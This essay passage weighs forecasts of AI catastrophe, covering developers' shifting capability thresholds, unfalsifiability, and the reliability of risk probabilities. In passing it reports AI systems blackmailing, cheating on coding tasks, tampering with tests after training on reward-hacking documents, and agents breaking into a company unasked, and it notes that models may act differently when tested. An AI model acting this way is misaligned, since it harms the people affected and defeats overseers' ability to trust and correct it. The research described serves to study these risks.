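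The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed even more often. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced it with a higher threshold, based on a doubling in the speed of AI progress. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's later estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is an example of this difficulty, because its range, from well below a doubling to well above one, is too wide to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold.

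Anthropic may have moved the threshold because its models were about to reach it, or because it found the old definition vague when applying it to a difficult case, which is when people usually notice such problems. The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so anyone can compare the wording. A better safeguard would be to judge each new model by both the old and the new wording for a year or so after a change.

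### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Mengesha and colleagues describe if-then commitments as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they specify who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. They add that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and that thresholds differ substantially between AI developers. For example, OpenAI gave Astra's cybersecurity abilities its highest label, but Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for such abilities, so the same model could trigger a slowdown at OpenAI and no specific rule at Anthropic.

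Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model powerful enough to accelerate research dramatically and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic decides whether a model is that powerful, and the company's leaders and trustees decide whether a report leaves out too much.

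Even a fully independent reviewer couldn't show that the safeguards had been necessary. If nobody uses Astra for a devastating cyberattack in its first year, that could be because the safeguards worked or because there would have been no such attack anyway. The drawbacks of the safeguards are much easier to see. OpenAI has warned that they may block legitimate work by mistake, and it will hear from security researchers who can't finish a job but not from criminals who give up. A company under commercial pressure will therefore hear more reasons to weaken its safeguards than to keep them, even if they are working.

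Open models, whose weights anyone can download, may eventually provide a better comparison. If an open model became as good at biology as the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI labelled High in July 2025, people could remove its safeguards, and its use would show what happens without the precaution. If many people used such a model for years and nobody came close to making a weapon with it, OpenAI's precaution was probably unnecessary at that level of capability. If investigators found that it had helped someone attempt an attack, the precaution would seem justified. This evidence would come too late for the original decision, and developers would by then be deciding what to do about much more capable models.

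## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve this treatment

Hospitals plan for pandemics and towns plan for floods using forecasts that nobody can check in advance. Some critics think forecasts of AI catastrophe don't deserve the same treatment. They object that nothing could prove these forecasts wrong, that the probabilities are guesses, that the warnings do harm, and that the people who issue them never say when they would stop. Some of these objections are reasons to doubt a forecast, while others are reasons not to publicise it, or not to spend much on it, even if it might be true.

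### The charge that nothing could refute the forecast

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. They argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it becomes powerful, just as nobody could have predicted that evolution would produce a species that loves ice cream. They think the AI's preferences will almost certainly differ from ours, and that it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own.

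Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They ask only that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory also predict something about weaker systems, so that people can test it in time. Otherwise, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and have always said afterwards that the new evidence was compatible with their theory.

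The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AI systems, including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, cheating on coding tasks by another, and an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares consider these signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and resembles that of humans, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler.

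S.K., who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong, points to behaviour that seems less human. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also argues that an AI with human drives would be little comfort, because preventing it from turning murderous might be as hard as preventing Germans from embracing Nazism.

Both sides argue inconsistently. If the blackmail is evidence for alien drives, millions of uneventful conversations are evidence against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train models to sound friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence about a model's drives. That is a good reason to give the conversations little weight, but not to ignore them. Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about present systems, yet they also say that it would most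 naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever observe. If the theory does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it.

S.K. better explains the absence of plots by arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying. On this view, the forecast's condition has not been met.

Defenders also point out that the optimistic view is equally untested, since nobody can yet check whether superintelligence built with current methods would be safe. But two untested claims needn't be equally probable. Barnett and colleagues compare the worry about hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Nobody can rule that out, but it is implausible without specific evidence. It is implausible because people have met many coworkers and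 almost none were poisoners. They have no such experience of superintelligence, so the comparison shows that a suspicion needs support, but not how much support there is for suspecting an AI of hidden motives.

A third reply is that a claim can be untestable for now and still be true. *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect*, a forum post prompted by the dispute over AI, describes imaginary people who have always lived in an underground bunker. They see objects fall, but never see two objects attract each other. Newton's theory of gravity would seem stranger to them than "things fall down", and they would have no realistic way to test one against the other. One reader added that in about 100 billion years, astronomers will be unable to confirm that distant galaxies exist, because those galaxies will have faded from view.

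These examples show that "unfalsifiable" doesn't mean "false", but the post asked only for claims that turned out to be true. Someone in the bunker could also have invented many untestable theories that were false. Nobody can say how often untestable theories are right without knowing how many were false. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* argues more generally that the relation between evidence and theory is too complicated for one simple test to sort good ideas from bad. That also means that rebutting the complaint that a theory is unfalsifiable doesn't make the theory good.

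### Whether these replies support near-certainty

The replies support keeping the forecast under consideration, but not the confidence with which Yudkowsky and Soares state it. One of them makes that confidence harder to explain. If nothing observed so far can distinguish the two views, then no observation so far can have made the pessimistic one more likely. By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 10% to 95% requires evidence that is 171 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that strong could have come out the other way, so the claim would have been testable.

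Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their confidence comes from argument rather than observation. People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A chess player who faces Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be sure she will lose.

But the chess player's confidence rests on a huge record of games between programs and people, and the rules guarantee that her opponent is trying to beat her. There is no such record or guarantee for superintelligence. In other fields, people who can predict an outcome can usually also predict some of what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can say where in the sky it will appear next week. AI may be an exception and become dangerous without clear warning, but a forecaster who is sure of the outcome and vague about everything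 before it should explain why.

She should also allow for a mistake in the argument. Suppose the argument makes disaster 99% likely if it is sound, there is a 70% chance that it is sound, and disaster is 10% likely otherwise. The overall probability is then about 72%:

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 72%

She would need to be about 96% sure of the argument to reach 95%. Few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist deserve that much confidence, and a central step in this one is disputed. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. AI training directly adjusts every number in the network, so they think it is more like learning than evolution. People raised to believe that lending money at interest is wrong usually do believe it, so people often get what they train for. S.K. answers that people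 raised to believe that sex outside marriage is wrong often have it anyway. Both examples are about people, and neither justifies much confidence about AI.

So unfalsifiability is a sound objection to near-certainty about AI catastrophe, but not to a moderate probability of it. Many people who warn about AI assign catastrophe only a moderate probability, including most of the concerned forecasters described earlier, whose median was about 20%.

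### The charge that the probabilities are guesses

Even a moderate probability needs a justification. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can support a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. But AI catastrophe has no similar past events to count, and suggested substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. She can also calculate the probability from a trusted model. Astronomers do this for asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and extrapolating to large ones, but that works because an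 asteroid is a purely physical system. If she can do neither, she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't help either, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently from their scores which forecaster was better.

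That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. An evaluator trying to catch the error would look only at rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million, her forecasts imply that about three will happen and that there is only about a 5% chance that none will. Evaluators can therefore detect this mistake in fields with hundreds of rare events to check. AI catastrophe isn't one of those fields, and skill at forecasting dam failures might not carry over to it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds even though their example exaggerates the difficulty.

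They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% on something that then happens. They think this encourages uncertain forecasters to report the upper end of their range.

The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, though nobody knows how large the effect is. The complaint about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The scoring rule encourages her to report the average, about 3.4%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. The average is the right number for planning because it determines the expected loss. A critic should instead ask why she thinks 10% is as likely as each of the lower values,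 since it accounts for nearly all of the 3.4%.

The spread of estimates is a greater problem for planners. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. In the earlier example with invented costs, a government should do nothing if the chance is below 0.4%, prepare if it is between 0.4% and 9.6%, and halt development if it is higher. The experts' estimates therefore cover all three options.

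### Whether doing nothing also assumes a probability

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If it does nothing because it considers all the estimates worthless, it is still acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 0.4%, at least given those costs.

This is a good reply to anyone who would do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. They reject restricting AI development. A 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify almost anything, including stopping AI, and they don't want a government to take such a step because of estimates made without a method. Their fear isn't exaggerated, since making the disaster ten times as bad in the earlier example was enough to make a halt the best option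 at a probability of just under 1%.

They also argue, without relying on probabilities, that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes those companies an explanation, and the intuitions of several experts are not enough.

That is a serious argument against coercion, but it is hard to apply consistently. Governments closed schools and shops in March 2020 partly because of projections that reasonable people disputed at the time. If governments had waited until no reasonable person disagreed, the hospitals would already have been full. A better version of the principle is that more severe restrictions require stronger evidence, which also follows from the thresholds in the example. Under this version, a rule requiring companies to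 test their models would need much weaker evidence than a ban would.

Narayanan and Kapoor weaken their case by claiming that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They leave the argument for this claim to a later essay. One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that people sometimes know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but someone who thinks that safety testing reduces the risk could give the same answer.

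Another reader raised a problem that neither side has solved. People estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask how much a deflection would help. AI has no clear equivalent of that assumption, because companies work on making their systems obedient just to sell them. As with *Report 9*, the meaning of a forecast depends on what "if nobody acts" includes. Two people who both say 5% may be assuming quite different amounts of safety work, and a planner who wants to know what extra work would achieve can't use either number until she finds out how much work it assumes.

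### The charge that warnings do harm

Some critics think the warnings have made AI more dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He thinks their claims gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to national survival. He cites a dispute in which Dario Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, then signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

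Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasters assumed officials would respond predictably and sensibly to a careful argument. Mock says they did not consider what impulsive or hostile people might do after hearing that AI was the most important technology in history. Marcus also thinks that false alarms now will make people ignore a true one later, and that talk of extinction distracts them from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography.

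*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 forum post by someone who has been in the AI safety community since 2011, gives an example from within that community. Its author thinks that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation connected with the community, arguably had its greatest effect on AI by helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

Fear of AI plausibly led some people to build it, and OpenAI's founders did talk about safety from the start. But estimating how much the warnings sped AI up requires a comparison with a world without them, which Marcus doesn't offer. ChatGPT attracted enormous numbers of users because it was useful, and investors would probably have noticed that without the warnings. Governments also have ordinary military reasons to want software that can write code and find security flaws. The warnings may have mattered more in the 2010s, when few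 products existed to attract investors, than they do now.

The claim about lost credibility depends on the warnings having been wrong. Mock writes that the forecasts have failed "nearly without exception". That is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, whose measurable predictions for 2025 came true at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. Marcus's examples are also out of date. In mid-2025, he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone asking them to. And no one has tested whether false alarms about AI make people ignore later warnings.

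Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare. He disagrees with the people he criticises mostly about dates and tone. If warnings with early dates bring in money for the companies and warnings with later ones don't, that is a reason to word warnings carefully, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

### Warnings as training data

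AI might also learn to misbehave from text about AI that misbehaves. Language models learn from internet text, which includes decades of stories and essays about machines that deceive people and seize power. If a model learns from them that AI acts this way, the warnings could be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense.

Researchers have tested this by controlling a model's training data. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) wrote fictional documents describing Anthropic's Claude as a model that often cheats to get a high score. The documents discussed the cheating without demonstrating it. A model trained further on them flattered users more and sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check its code. The kind of training companies use before releasing a model then removed the worst of this behaviour, but subtler traces remained.

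In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

These experiments show that the mechanism is real, but not that published warnings have made any commercial model dangerous. The researchers wrote the documents for the experiments and used them in higher concentrations than are found on the internet. The models in the second study were also far smaller than the leading ones. And a model might learn as much from science fiction, which would exist even without researchers' warnings.

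Even if the effect is large, withholding warnings would be a poor solution, because developers can leave alarming documents out of the training data while people still read them. Developers can also add reassuring documents, which the second study suggests works well. The results slightly favour Barnett and colleagues over Yudkowsky and Soares, because they suggest that training data affects behaviour fairly predictably. But if descriptions of bad behaviour in training data can change a model, developers may also be shaping their models in ways they don't intend.

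### The demand for a stopping point

Any harm the warnings do matters more if they never end. *Consider chilling out in 2028* mainly proposes a "stop loss", a term for an investor's instruction to sell a share if it falls to a preset price. If January 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today" (mid-2025), the proposal is for people who worry about AI to pause and seriously reconsider.

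The post suggests that some of the fear comes from personal pain that people project onto the world. Such people would always find new reasons for alarm, so the danger would seem to grow every year without ever arriving. The author presents this as a possibility and admits it is hard to disprove. It also can't settle whether AI is dangerous, because anxious people are sometimes right. A more practical concern is that fear exhausts people. It helps them escape a burning house, but if the danger unfolds over decades, they will wear themselves out long before they find a solution.

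A self-defeating forecast could spoil the test. *AI 2027* attracted much attention, so if its predictions fail, its supporters could claim that the attention prevented them from coming true. To avoid this, the post asks people to say beforehand what they would expect to see in 2028 if the forecast had changed events and what they would expect if it had simply been wrong.

Readers objected mainly to the date. One replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the crucial period to be around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict about 80% of registered predictions. Others preferred a date in the early 2030s, because by then companies will struggle to keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. If AI hasn't become transformative before that slowdown, they expect it to take much longer.

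The more likely a forecaster thought it was that something dramatic would happen before 2028, the more her view should lose credibility if nothing does. Suppose an observer thinks a worried view and a sceptical view are equally likely to be right, and the sceptical view implies that nothing dramatic will happen before 2028. If nothing does, the probability of the worried view should fall from 50% to 17% if it implied an 80% chance of something dramatic by then, but only to 44% if it implied a 20% chance. A single date for judging all forecasters would therefore be too lenient to some and too harsh to others, so each forecaster's date should be based on her own forecast.

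"Basically like it does today" is also too vague for a stop loss, which works for investors because nobody can argue about the price of a share. By autumn 2026, AI agents had attacked real companies and OpenAI had paused some of its training. A worried reader will say that the situation has plainly changed since 2025. The post's author could reply that the post predicted this growing sense of alarm without an actual catastrophe.

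A level of capability would be a better stopping point than a date, for the reason Alexander gave with his example of a drug and its dose. A forecaster could commit to halving her estimate if AI systems do nearly all the research at several large companies for three years and investigators find no serious attempt to escape human control. Her critics should make a similar commitment. Barnett and colleagues expect problems to appear while AI is still weak enough for people to correct them, so they could say what kind of incident, or what failure to correct one, would convince them they were wrong.

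### AI beside pandemics, climate change and Y2K

*Consider chilling out in 2028* describes parents who had heard many warnings of catastrophe and shrugged at each new one. When they were young, people told them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Later they heard warnings about overpopulation, Y2K, climate change and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012.

A list of earlier disaster warnings can't show how seriously to take the next one, because the warnings have so little in common. The Mayan calendar gave no reason to expect a disaster, Y2K was a real bug, and climate change is happening. It is more useful to compare AI with particular cases on the points that matter to a planner.

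| | Pandemics | Climate change | Y2K | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Several in the past century | Warming already measured | None, but people could simulate it | None, only smaller incidents |
| Is the mechanism known? | Yes, though not how deadly the next virus will be | Yes, the basic physics | Yes, in detail | Disputed |
| Can people recover? | Society can, the dead cannot | Slowly, if at all | Usually, by repairing the software | Not from extinction |
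| Cost of acting | Modest for vaccines, enormous for lockdowns | Large, spread over decades | Large, paid once | Modest for testing, possibly enormous for a halt |
| Who gains from the warning? | Vaccine makers | Clean-energy firms | Consultants | Safety groups, and perhaps AI companies |

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are weakest on past cases and mechanism, which help people estimate a probability. A virologist can use earlier pandemics to estimate a range for how deadly the next one will be, and a climate scientist has measurements and physics. A bank in 1999 could test its own software for the Y2K bug. Developers can also test an AI in a closed setting, but S.K. points out that a model may detect that it is being tested. It could then behave differently, whereas a pension program runs the same way in a test as in normal use.

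A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should be much less confident in that number than an epidemiologist who puts the chance of a pandemic at 10%. That doesn't mean she should lower it. Not knowing how a disaster would happen also means not knowing how to prevent it, which makes the danger harder to dismiss as well as to establish.

AI looks most alarming on the question of whether people could recover from a mistake, and this is where Barnett and colleagues disagree most directly with Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people will get only one try, because mistakes are survivable only until an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Whatever methods people have developed by then must work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They compare a future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily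 shut down but which also couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to stay in that intermediate position for a long time, and people to use the time to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

The disagreement matters in practice because the case for acting early depends on how likely a clear warning is to come in time. Suppose the government in the earlier example has a fourth option, to wait and halt only if an unmistakable sign of danger appears. In the safe world, the government loses nothing by waiting. In the dangerous world, it loses 50 if the sign comes in time and 1,000 if it doesn't.

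If the sign has a 90% chance of coming in time, an immediate halt is the best choice only when the danger is more than 34% likely. If that chance is 50% or lower, the threshold stays at 9.6%. Someone who thinks the danger is 20% likely can therefore reasonably oppose a halt if she agrees with Barnett and colleagues about gradual progress, but she should support one if she thinks people will get only one try, with no clear sign beforehand.

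Evidence can also help answer this question before any catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was a visible problem in a system too weak to do lasting damage, which is what Barnett and colleagues would expect. But OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to trace the attack to its own agents. That is less encouraging, because such a warning helps only if people notice it and respond before the next system is more powerful.

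The burdens of precautions vary as much within each case as between cases. Officials needed less evidence to buy vaccines than to close schools, and the same is true of AI policies. Testing, monitoring and legal powers to shut down a dangerous system are closer to buying vaccines, while a long international halt to AI development is closer to a lockdown with no agreed end.

The interests of people who warn of AI catastrophe are a reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. The Y2K bug was real even though consultants made money from it. AI companies may gain when people think their products are powerful enough to be dangerous, though they also risk regulation, and safety groups depend on worried donors. People who dispute the warnings have interests too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open their essay by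 saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their interests don't weaken their arguments about evolution and gradual progress, but a reader who discounts a safety group's warnings because of its funding should also discount the Mechanize founders' reassurances.

### When "planning input" becomes an excuse

AI's weaknesses in this comparison limit how far the planning defence can justify forecasts of AI catastrophe. A forecaster can reasonably call her warning an input to planning if the preparations she wants are worthwhile at a probability she can defend. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 was almost exactly the probability at which preparing became worthwhile in the example.

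A forecaster can't defend her claim as a planning scenario if she uses one probability to ask for action and another to answer criticism. Suppose she tells a minister that disaster is nearly certain and that he must halt AI development, but when he asks for evidence, she replies that it was only a scenario and that planners don't need predictions. The minister should ask how likely the disaster must be for a halt to be worthwhile, and then ask her to defend that probability as a forecast. If she won't, he can still take her scenario seriously as a reason to prepare.

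This treatment also fails if the forecaster changes the condition after it has been met. If someone builds a superintelligence and people survive, a defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the techniques had changed too much for their forecast to apply. He may be right, but he should be able to show that he defined the condition the same way before the superintelligence was built.

Sceptics who conclude that the government should do nothing because the forecast is unfalsifiable are treating the catastrophe as less than 0.4% likely without giving a reason. They need an argument for that low number as much as the forecaster needs one for a high number.

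Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to cooperate to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. In the example, a halt is the best choice if the probability of catastrophe is above 9.6%, or above 34% if a clear warning sign would probably come in time. Their proposal therefore doesn't require the near-certainty in their title, and rejecting "everyone dies" isn't enough to reject the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to defend a probability above the relevant threshold and show that the ban would hold, because in the example a halt that left a careless rival free to build the same system lost more than doing nothing.
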